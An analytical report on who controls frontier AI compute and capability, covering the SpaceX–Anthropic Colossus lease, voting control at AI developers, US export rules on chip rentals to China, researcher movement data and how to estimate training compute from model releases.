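A developer can often use a chip only while somebody else allows it. The pension fund's tenant, for example, depends on an operator that can cut off the electricity and on a foreign government that can bar it from using the chips. Both powers come from documents such as leases and regulations, some of which outsiders can read. Neither is visible in a chip count or a satellite image.

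### Seven powers to look for

| Power | Where to look | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Termination rights | Contracts described in stock market filings | Who can end the deal, from what date, and with how much notice |
| Priority over capacity | Cloud contracts, prospectuses | Whether the owner can take chips back for its own use |
| Exclusivity | Partnership announcements | Whether the developer may use another supplier |
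| Voting shares and board seats | Charters, prospectuses, proxy statements | Who can replace the directors |
| Custody of model weights | Licenses, cloud agreements | Who holds a working copy, and who may legally run it |
| Export law | Regulations, license conditions | Which chips and users the law covers |
| Emergency powers | Statutes, court rulings | What a government can order, and whether a court can overturn it |

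Someone may hold one of these powers on paper and never be able to afford to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest looking at how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which they consider more informative than the number of outright stops. Outsiders rarely have that figure for a supplier and its customer. They can make a rough estimate of what it would cost the supplier to withdraw:

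Cost of withdrawing = income lost + penalties − income from the next best use of the chips

This leaves out lawsuits, retaliation and the damage to the supplier's reputation, so it is usually too low.

Penalties alone can make the right to withdraw from a deal nearly useless. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the company's stock market listing, describes an option to buy Cursor, a maker of programming software, for $60 billion. SpaceX can drop the option, but it would then owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for deferred services. In the same part of the filing, SpaceX describes its lease of computing capacity to Anthropic and mentions no fee for ending it.

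### Anthropic's lease of Colossus

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips in SpaceX's two Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Over the full term, Anthropic would pay nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, Bloomberg, 2026). But either company can leave on 90 days' notice, so at any moment the deal binds them for only about three months, or $3.75 billion in payments.

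The public descriptions of the lease changed within two weeks. In the original filing of May 20, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the 90 days' notice had no waiting period. A week later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the lease was for 180 days and that both sides had a 90-day right of cancellation. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that "we might need it back at some point" if computing capacity became very scarce. In the amended filing of June 1, SpaceX added that neither side could give notice during the first three months.

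Musk may have meant only that three months plus 90 days comes to about 180 days. The Next Web took him to mean that neither company could give notice until 180 days had passed, which would have moved the earliest possible end of the lease from about November 2026 to about February 2027. The difference no longer matters much because both waiting periods are over. If either company gave notice in early December, the lease would end in early March.

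SpaceX also says in the filing that the arrangement lets it earn money from the chips now and still reallocate them to its own projects later. SpaceX develops the Grok models, so Anthropic is renting from a competitor that has openly kept the right to take the chips back.

How much of Anthropic's compute is at stake depends first on which chips it rents. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100e. If the other 105,000 or so are Blackwells in Colossus 2, they add about 265,000, for a total of roughly 570,000 H100e. Anthropic's total is less certain, so it is worth trying several estimates:

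| Basis for Anthropic's total | Total H100e | Share rented from SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter spending, with everything outside Colossus at $1.50 per H100e-hour | 2.4 million | 23% |
| OpenAI's forecast of 3–4 GW by the end of 2026 | 3.0 million | 19% |
| Outside forecasts of fourfold growth during 2026 | 4.8 million | 12% |

SpaceX could therefore withdraw between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's compute in about three months. Colossus makes up a much larger share of Anthropic's spending, 38% of the third-quarter bill, because its rent is about $3 per H100e-hour, twice the price that the first row assumes for Anthropic's other chips. An analyst who used spending to estimate Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX would badly overstate it.

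Under the agreements, Anthropic retains ownership of its models and data, so SpaceX could take away the hardware but would have no right to run Claude on it. On the two forecasts in the table, 570,000 H100e equals about two to four months of Anthropic's compute growth in 2026. If it lost Colossus, Anthropic would probably have a bad quarter but remain a frontier developer. It would probably have to do less research or lower the customer usage limits it raised when it got the chips.

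It is harder to tell whether SpaceX could afford to withdraw. The lease is worth $15 billion a year, and The Next Web reports that xAI had revenue of only $3.2 billion in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion from operations. A company that had just sold shares on the strength of that income would be reluctant to give it up. But chip rental prices have risen since May. At the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, the same capacity would bring in about $1.9 billion a month. If the chips stood idle for a month between tenants, the higher rent would make up the loss in about two months. That assumes someone would rent all 325,000 chips at Google's price, which is doubtful. Still, the chip shortage that would make withdrawal more harmful to Anthropic also reduces the amount SpaceX would lose by withdrawing.

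Either company could also use the 90-day right to renegotiate the rent by threatening to withdraw. SpaceX could ask for a higher rent, and Anthropic would have three months to accept or find chips elsewhere. Anthropic could likewise ask for a lower rent if prices fell.

Anthropic rents compute from Google, another competitor, as well as from SpaceX, so competitors own a larger share of its compute than the table suggests. Google's terms for withdrawing its part, including how quickly it could do so, may be quite different from SpaceX's.

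### Who can replace the directors

A contract may give SpaceX the right to end the lease, but people have to decide to use it. SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board on their own. SpaceX expected Musk to hold most of the Class B shares after the listing, so he can choose or remove a majority of the directors. Nasdaq's rules exempt a company controlled this way from having a mostly independent board. In practice, Musk can probably decide whether a competitor keeps its 570,000 H100e.

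At other developers, one or two people or a single body also holds the final vote. Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of Meta's votes in 2025, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of Alphabet's. The founders of both companies own a far smaller share of the stock than of the votes, so a list of the largest investors would misidentify who has control. Before its listing, Anthropic gave the right to elect most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board.

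Voting power is a slow form of control. A shareholder with a majority of the votes can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, who can change a decision about a model or a data center. This process is quick when the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, as at SpaceX and Meta. It is much slower for a foundation or trust whose members have other jobs and rely on the company's managers for information. Their legal right to replace the board may be as strong as Musk's at SpaceX, but they would need to notice a problem, agree on it, and find new directors while employees and investors objected.

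Microsoft's position at OpenAI shows why share ownership is a poor measure of an investor's power. Until January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The companies then replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft its new computing business before going elsewhere. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. After the reorganization, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and a license to its models until 2032.

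Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI doesn't let it choose OpenAI's board. Its license probably matters more, because a company that has the weights and the right to run them can keep serving a model even if the developer wants it to stop. Microsoft has lost most of its power to restrict where OpenAI gets its chips, but it has kept access to what OpenAI makes with them. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated again in April 2026, so an analyst should check the date of any description of their deal.

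### Chinese developers and rented chips

Chinese companies cannot freely buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, but until November 2026 they could legally rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their compute this way, largely from data centers in Southeast Asia, and another 22% from smuggled chips. 정 (2026), in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, took these figures from a Wall Street Journal report. The think tank expected Chinese companies' total to grow as follows if nothing changed:

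| Chinese AI compute | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8 million |
| All sources | 4.6 million H100e | 8.8 million H100e | 4.2 million |

Rented chips would have provided 43% of Chinese developers' growth in 2027. A government that cut off these rentals would therefore do more to slow that growth than to shrink what the developers already have.

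The rental estimate has little independent support. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives the same 1 million and 2.8 million, citing the South China Morning Post, but the figures match so exactly that both probably come from the think tank's report. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) also concludes that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share of the world's compute at about an eighth including rented chips, which is at least higher, as expected, than the 9% that Epoch AI's figures give without them.

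The American government can cut off access to rented chips more easily than to smuggled ones. It has no practical way to withdraw a smuggled chip once it is running in China. But a rented chip in Malaysia belongs to a company that may want to buy more from Nvidia next year, so the government could put pressure on that company by threatening to block the sale.

### The case of Megaspeed

It can be hard to tell who really controls a company that rents out chips. Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The law at the time generally allowed this if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China.

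On paper, Megaspeed passed that test. But Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba, its biggest known customer, had lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. If Megaspeed failed to repay the loan, Alibaba might end up with that business. Grunewald also cites reports that journalists who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees, who said most of the directors were in China. An analyst who checked only the company register would have seen a Singaporean owner and missed these links to China.

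None of that proves Alibaba controlled the chips. Lenders often take collateral, and many companies have small offices in Singapore. Suppose a rental company secretly run from China is 60% likely to have a major Chinese customer as its secured lender, and an independent company is 10% likely to have one. The loan would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of hidden control. The tiny office is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that own servers in other people's data centers need few staff.

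Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request and could not locate about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. It later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

### How Washington closed the rental route

For years the American government had a way to restrict these cloud rentals and didn't use it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, pointed out in May that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, could attach conditions to its licenses for exporting chips. Carnegie suggested that the government might have held back deliberately, because the rentals let it see what Chinese companies were doing and gave it something to threaten them with later.

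Others doubted that BIS had this power. The bureau built its authority around the movement of physical goods, and *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to settle the matter. Commerce had also shelved a draft rule to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. An analyst reading these records in the summer could reasonably have concluded that nothing would happen soon.

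The rule came out in mid-November, during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The department that held the formal power therefore did not make the decision to use it, and its shelved drafts had been poor predictors of what the government would do.

The rule avoids the argument over cloud contracts by regulating the chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter or reseller needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers later changes of use,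 so an operator can't import chips for a local customer and then switch them to a Chinese one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

This matches the "about 750" in press reports. If the developer renting the pension fund's 50,000 H200s had a Chinese parent, the cluster would be about 66 times the limit, even though neither the fund nor the operator is Chinese.

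A cluster of 758 H100s needs only about 1.1 MW, so it is far too small to find reliably from satellite images. The government will have to rely on customer records, informants and Nvidia. Operators might also split their Chinese customers among several buildings. The rule adds together data centers that share work over a network, but someone still has to discover the link. The rule also exempts recommender systems under certain conditions, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a customer was training a recommender or a frontier model.

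The rule gives the US government less direct control over chips that are already abroad. Operators that were serving Chinese customers before it took effect on November 19 have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". The government can't switch off a server in Malaysia, so the threat works only on operators that want more American chips. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

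The rule may not cover chips in the United States. As the Carnegie Endowment explained, selling chips to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

### Nvidia's own restrictions

Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer without waiting for a law. A week before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. If the quota applied to capacity, an operator with 50,000 H100e could still rent 24,500 of them to Chinese companies, about 32 times what the government now allows without a license. Nvidia had an obvious interest in offering a mild limit before Washington imposed a strict one. After the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

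How others behave is often the best evidence that a power is real. Before the rule, Chinese companies were already trying to reserve capacity abroad, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Nvidia capacity to Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. 정 also reports that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses its overseas compute. The canceled purchase is stronger evidence than Moonshot's forecast because DAMAC gave up a planned investment, while Moonshot gave up nothing by making a forecast.

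The rule could still prove weak. BIS might grant many licenses, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between enforcing the controls firmly and trading them away in negotiations with China, but considers a middle path more likely than either. BIS planned to increase its export control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress funds them. By late February, outsiders should be able to see whether operators in Malaysia have dropped their Chinese customers, obtained licenses or kept serving those customers without licenses.

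### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also try to control a company it buys from. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it can use to keep a company's products out of military systems and contracts.

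Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon may designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California ruled in August against a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

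Anthropic declined to supply its model without conditions, and the Pentagon declined to buy on those terms and then tried to keep others from using Claude in its supply chain. Anthropic didn't get the assurances it wanted about military use, and the designation doesn't give the Pentagon the unrestricted copy of Claude it wanted. A government can go further in an emergency. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president order American companies to put government contracts ahead of others, though it is uncertain how far this law could force a developer to change a model.

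The appeals court's reasoning is evidence about who controls a model after a sale. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Pentagon would have had little reason to worry if it believed that customers fully control the models they license. A buyer that downloads open weights and runs them on its own chips doesn't have this problem, although it still has to trust whoever trained the model.

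The consequences of refusal have so far been tolerable for both Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic completed a record stock market listing while the designation was in force, and the Pentagon could turn to other developers. The consequences would be much worse for the Pentagon if it badly needed a capability that only one company had.

### What the public record leaves out

SpaceX described its lease because it was selling shares to the public. A private owner with the same lease would have had no reason to disclose it. The filing only summarizes the lease, which may contain clauses about early repayment, minimum service or disputes that change how useful the 90-day right is.

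A few words can change the estimate a great deal. Someone who read only "through May 2029" would have credited Anthropic with three years of secure capacity, but the next sentences reduced that to about three months. That twelvefold error is larger than almost any in the chip counts. Press coverage doesn't help much, since Bloomberg and Willison were both working from the same filing.

SpaceX's prospectus deserves more weight than Musk's posts, but companies can legally omit a lot from one. Regulations are easier to trust because they are public and apply as written, although a government may enforce them selectively.

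### Many hands or a few chokepoints

If control is as scattered as Rosenbacke and colleagues think, no single party can shut down the whole system. The Colossus lease fits this description fairly well. SpaceX can withdraw the chips but not the model, Anthropic can end SpaceX's income from the lease, and either could eventually find another partner.

The rival view is that a few chokepoints matter much more than the rest. SpaceX argues in its filing that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack", meaning chips, data centers and power. It presents all three to investors as its advantage, so it has an interest in making this claim. But the events of November support the view. One regulation and one instruction from Nvidia disrupted supplies to four countries within days, and they threatened more than two-fifths of the growth in Chinese compute that the Institute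 for Progress had expected.

The two views partly concern different time spans. A developer that already has its weights and running chips is hard to stop quickly, because it depends on many suppliers and can usually replace one of them. Its growth over the next two years depends on new chips, and there are few alternatives to Nvidia, Google and TSMC for those. Chokepoints therefore mostly affect who will have advanced capabilities later.

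Powers to cut off access are mostly powers to refuse, so the developer still usually decides what a model is used for. At several of the largest developers, whoever holds voting control makes that decision.

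## Following researchers between employers

Whoever has voting control of a developer still needs people who can build and run its models. If the dozen engineers who run a developer's model on a leased cluster left for a rival, the chip count, the lease and the power use would stay the same, but the developer might struggle to improve the model. Researchers changing employers can also reveal a project before it has chips or a name. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her startup in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

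Employees can sometimes decide who runs a company by threatening to leave, so an analyst who reads only the company's charter may misjudge who is in control. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

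### Where the data come from

| Source | What it can show | Who or what is missing | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional profiles | Moves between employers | People who keep no profile or a vague one | Weeks to more than a year |
| Paper author lists | Who worked together, and where | People who don't publish | Months to years after the work |
| Job postings | Skills and places a company is hiring for | Senior people whom companies recruit directly | Days |
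| Visa and labor filings | Employer, job title, workplace and wage | Citizens and permanent residents | About a quarter |
| Departure announcements | Exact dates, sometimes reasons | Almost everyone who isn't well known | None |

Online professional profiles provide the largest samples. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues searched job titles and descriptions in about 535 million employment records from 58 countries for 213 AI-related terms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) describes a similar search of 460 million American job records, which identified about 1.2 million AI workers. A keyword search would probably miss someone who gives only the title "member of technical staff", which is common at frontier developers. Li and colleagues also included only publicly listed companies, which left out OpenAI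 and Anthropic, and stopped at 2022 because later profiles were too incomplete.

Job-posting data have the opposite problem of including too much. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), uses data from the company Lightcast. Lightcast counts an advertisement as an AI job if it mentions any of over 300 skills, including Microsoft Copilot, sorting algorithms and interactive kiosks. A national total counted this way is weak evidence about frontier research. A group of postings for chip-cluster engineers in a town with no announced data center would be much more useful.

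American employers who want to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas must file an application with the Labor Department, which publishes the details. An employer can file one and never make the hire, but false statements on it carry legal penalties.

Departure announcements appear quickly, but people choose which reasons to give. In October 2025 the researcher Yao Shunyu wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because he objected to Anthropic executives' statements about China, as The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports. Another AI researcher with the same name left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent at about the same time. Software that matches records by name could easily merge their records.

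### Who is gaining researchers

The best current figures for individual developers come from Zeki Data, a British company that follows 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's estimates. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

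These ratios partly measure growth:

Hires per departure = 1 + annual growth rate ÷ annual departure rate

A company that loses 10% of its researchers a year hires 11 for each one who leaves if it doubles in size, but only 3.7 if it grows by 27%. Zeki puts average annual growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of its researchers that year and OpenAI about 21%. Anthropic therefore does seem to keep its researchers better than OpenAI, though by somewhat less than the ratios of hires to departures suggest.

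Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2% of the people who left in the past year specialized in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hired about two people for each one it lost, it hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 who left, so their number may be rising while their share of the staff falls. The figures also don't measure whether the new specialists are as good as those who left. In June 2026 DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's colleagues soon followed him. The AlphaFold2 paper, which describes the protein-structure system behind Jumper's prize, has 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left DeepMind.

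Li and colleagues found that, across listed companies more generally, the top tenth of employers received 73.0% of AI hires in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. Other hiring was even more concentrated, at about 83%. Companies also lost their lead more often in AI hiring than in other hiring. In the United States, 72.6% of the firms at the center of the AI hiring network were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% of those at the center of the network for other workers. A large share of this year's AI hires is therefore weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

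### Researchers who trained in China

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019, and published that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. Although few returned, one of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, a major developer.

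In a study for the Hoover Institution (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the careers of the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 53.5% had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The true share among all 356 could be from 41% to 65%, depending on the 85 with no known affiliation. Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. That figure is weak evidence of how often Chinese researchers go home, because people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly live in China.

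The two studies are compatible because most of the established researchers stayed in America, and DeepSeek could build strong models largely with people who had never worked there. Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about new arrivals. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, American institutions' share of sampled authors fell from 59% to 42%, while China's rose from 11% to 28%.

Stanford HAI reports a much steeper change, using Zeki's data on authors and inventors. The number moving to the United States fell by 89% from 2017 and by 80% in the last year. Its chart instead shows arrivals minus departures, which averaged 324.6 at the 2022 peak and 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages. If so, the United States gained about 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 a year at the peak. It already had 220,520 authors and inventors.

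Part of the latest fall is probably an artifact of late reporting, because people often update their profiles months after moving, and Zeki assumes they remain in their last known country until then. Zeki averages the figures over 12 months, which smooths them but doesn't correct for this delay. The data also exclude China, so they can't show how many researchers are moving there from America.

### Hiring a company without buying it

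In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI startup Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company, so a register of owners would have shown no takeover. Britain's competition authority still decided the deal counted as a merger, then cleared it.

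Profile data would have made the deal obvious. A company of 70 that loses 20% of its staff a year normally loses about one person a month, and those who leave go to different employers. When most of the staff join one employer at once, ordinary turnover is a very unlikely explanation. A large license payment to the company they left makes an absorption even more likely.

The researchers' move to Microsoft suggested that it wanted an alternative to OpenAI. But until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing human-level AI on its own, which limited what the team could build.

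Google's deal with Windsurf, a maker of programming software, divided the company differently. In July 2025, after OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf collapsed, Google paid $2.4 billion for a nonexclusive license and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers, including much of the research leadership. Days later another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and most of the staff.

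People can also leave again. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a similar deal with Character.AI, largely to bring back Shazeer, a co-founder of the startup. He left for OpenAI 22 months later. Google kept its license but lost the person who seems to have been the main reason for the price.

### What Meta's recruits produced

In the spring of 2025 Meta had one of the world's largest chip fleets, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers. That June it agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million.

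The laboratory released its first model ten months later, in April 2026 (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark*). In September, Meta said its latest version had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). A model it released in October was within two points of the leader on one published index (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). An analyst who predicted a stronger Meta from the hiring in mid-2025 would have been right, but would have waited more than a year for good evidence.

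The recruits probably deserve some of the credit, since Meta's chips alone had not been enough to produce a leading model before they came. But Meta also bought many more chips in the meantime, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

Zuckerberg still has most of the votes, so control over the results did not pass to the researchers. Chen notes that the October models are proprietary, whereas anyone could download Llama's weights. The hiring data suggested that Meta would become more capable, but not that it would keep its best models to itself.

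### When researchers stop publishing

Flerov inferred a secret bomb project from missing physics papers, but AI researchers have many ordinary reasons to publish less. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that those who moved to top technology firms published less afterward. The moves removed about 1,000 AI papers a year from public view. Having a paper accepted at a leading conference also raised a researcher's chance of joining such a firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. Some of the most promising authors will therefore publish less soon after a success, even when no secret project is involved.

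New rules have the same effect. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers. Such a policy makes silence less informative, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5% of a company's researchers join a secret project and 95% of those stop publishing:

| Share of other researchers who stop publishing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a silent researcher is on the project |
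|---|---|---|
| 15%, under the old policy | 6.3 | 25% |
| 50%, under the new policy | 1.9 | 9% |

A company can hide a secret team by having its other researchers publish less too. An analyst can learn more from groups than from individuals. If eight frequent coauthors stop publishing in the same quarter while colleagues in the same field continue, a company-wide policy is a poor explanation. The eight may still have moved to a product rather than a secret project, as some of the AlphaFold team did when DeepMind reassigned them to Gemini.

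### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so the number of engineers has become a weaker measure of how much research a company can do. Suppose one developer has 1,000 researchers and an internal model that triples their output, while a rival has 2,000 researchers and a model that raises theirs by a quarter. The first does the work of 3,000 unaided researchers and the second does the work of 2,500, although the second employs twice as many people. AI agents need chips to run on, so as they do more of the research, compute becomes a better guide to research capacity.

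An AI company's capacity could grow while its staff shrinks, if AI does more of the work. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from 2024, though AI may not explain all of the decline. Frontier AI developers have kept hiring quickly, which suggests they still find additional researchers valuable.

It is less clear whether a single departure will matter more or less. A researcher who leaves loses access to the old employer's unreleased models, so may be less productive elsewhere. But someone who knows an important training method may no longer need a large team to reproduce it, because agents can write the code. The second effect seems likely to matter more when the new employer also has a strong model.

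The most important people may then be the few who can use the best internal model without restrictions or change those restrictions. Their names are on access lists that outsiders can't see. Automation would also weaken threats to resign, like the one that brought Altman back, because agents could do much of the work of anyone who left.

### How far to trust the evidence

Data on researchers are a much better measure of who could build a capability than of who decides on its use. Errors in the data are also hard to estimate, because developers don't publish staff lists to check them against. Nolan warns that Zeki may undercount people in the roles it follows. Moderate errors wouldn't change the ranking of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by hires per departure, but a small change in DeepMind's ratio could be noise.

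A company can't easily fake the arrival of a famous researcher, who would object, but hiding the arrival of a lesser-known one is very easy because the person only has to leave an old profile unchanged. Profile data are therefore least reliable for secret projects, where an analyst would most like to use them.

Several published figures also share sources. Zeki supplied the company figures in Fortune and the migration figures in the AI Index, and the data company Revelio Labs supplied the profiles for both large keyword studies. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* repeats the finding that 87 of 100 researchers stayed and adds no new evidence.

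Former employees can sometimes explain things the data doesn't show, such as who approved a training run. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programs would probably work well for checking a wide range of claims about AI development. Movement data can help inspectors decide whom to ask.

### The cost to the people tracked

A database of researchers exposes individuals, unlike a count of chips. It can include their nationality, employer and specialty, often without their knowledge, and a list of people with access to model weights would be useful to spies. Researchers of Chinese origin have particular reason to worry. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Many of the prosecutions that had alarmed them later collapsed. Tracking that makes people feel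 like suspects could also drive away the researchers a country wants to keep.

Most questions about control can be answered without naming individual researchers. An analyst can publish the number of people who moved between two companies, leave out groups so small that their members could be identified, and delete the individual records afterward. The case for naming executives and directors is stronger, because they make the decisions and their appointments are usually public.

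## Reading model releases

A released model shows what its developer could do by the day it finished training. Outsiders can test the model, which they can't do with a chip fleet or a research team, so a release measures capability more directly than any other indicator. But it gives only a lower bound on the developer's current capability, because the developer may already have had a better model on the day of release and has kept working since. The documents published with a model sometimes contain enough detail to estimate the training compute and identify the chips used.

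### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In a dense model, every parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) takes part in processing every token, which is a word or a piece of one. For such a model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

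Many recent models are sparse, so they use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and the formula needs the number of active parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but activates 32 billion at a time. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI lists the same figure and labels it "Confident". An analyst who used all one trillion parameters would have calculated a figure 31 times too high.

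The estimate is much weaker for K2's successor, Kimi K3, because Moonshot did not say how many tokens it trained the model on. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses 35 trillion, the figure that the delivery company Meituan disclosed for its model LongCat 2.0. K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, so the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Cunningham's 2.4 × 10²⁵. If Moonshot used no more tokens than it had for K2, the total would be less than half that.

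The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. DeepSeek's July 2026 update of V4 Flash had the same size and design as the April version, and its gains came from extra training of this kind. A calculation from parameters and the original training tokens would give the same result for both versions. The update scores five points higher on Epoch AI's general index than the larger V4 Pro did in April, a gap equal to more than a third of a year's progress at the frontier.

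For closed models, outsiders usually know neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens. Epoch AI gives no training compute for most of these models and labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "Speculative". It puts Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K2.5, released six months later, used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 1/86 as much, and scores slightly higher. Methods improve so quickly that a strong model is poor evidence of a large training run.

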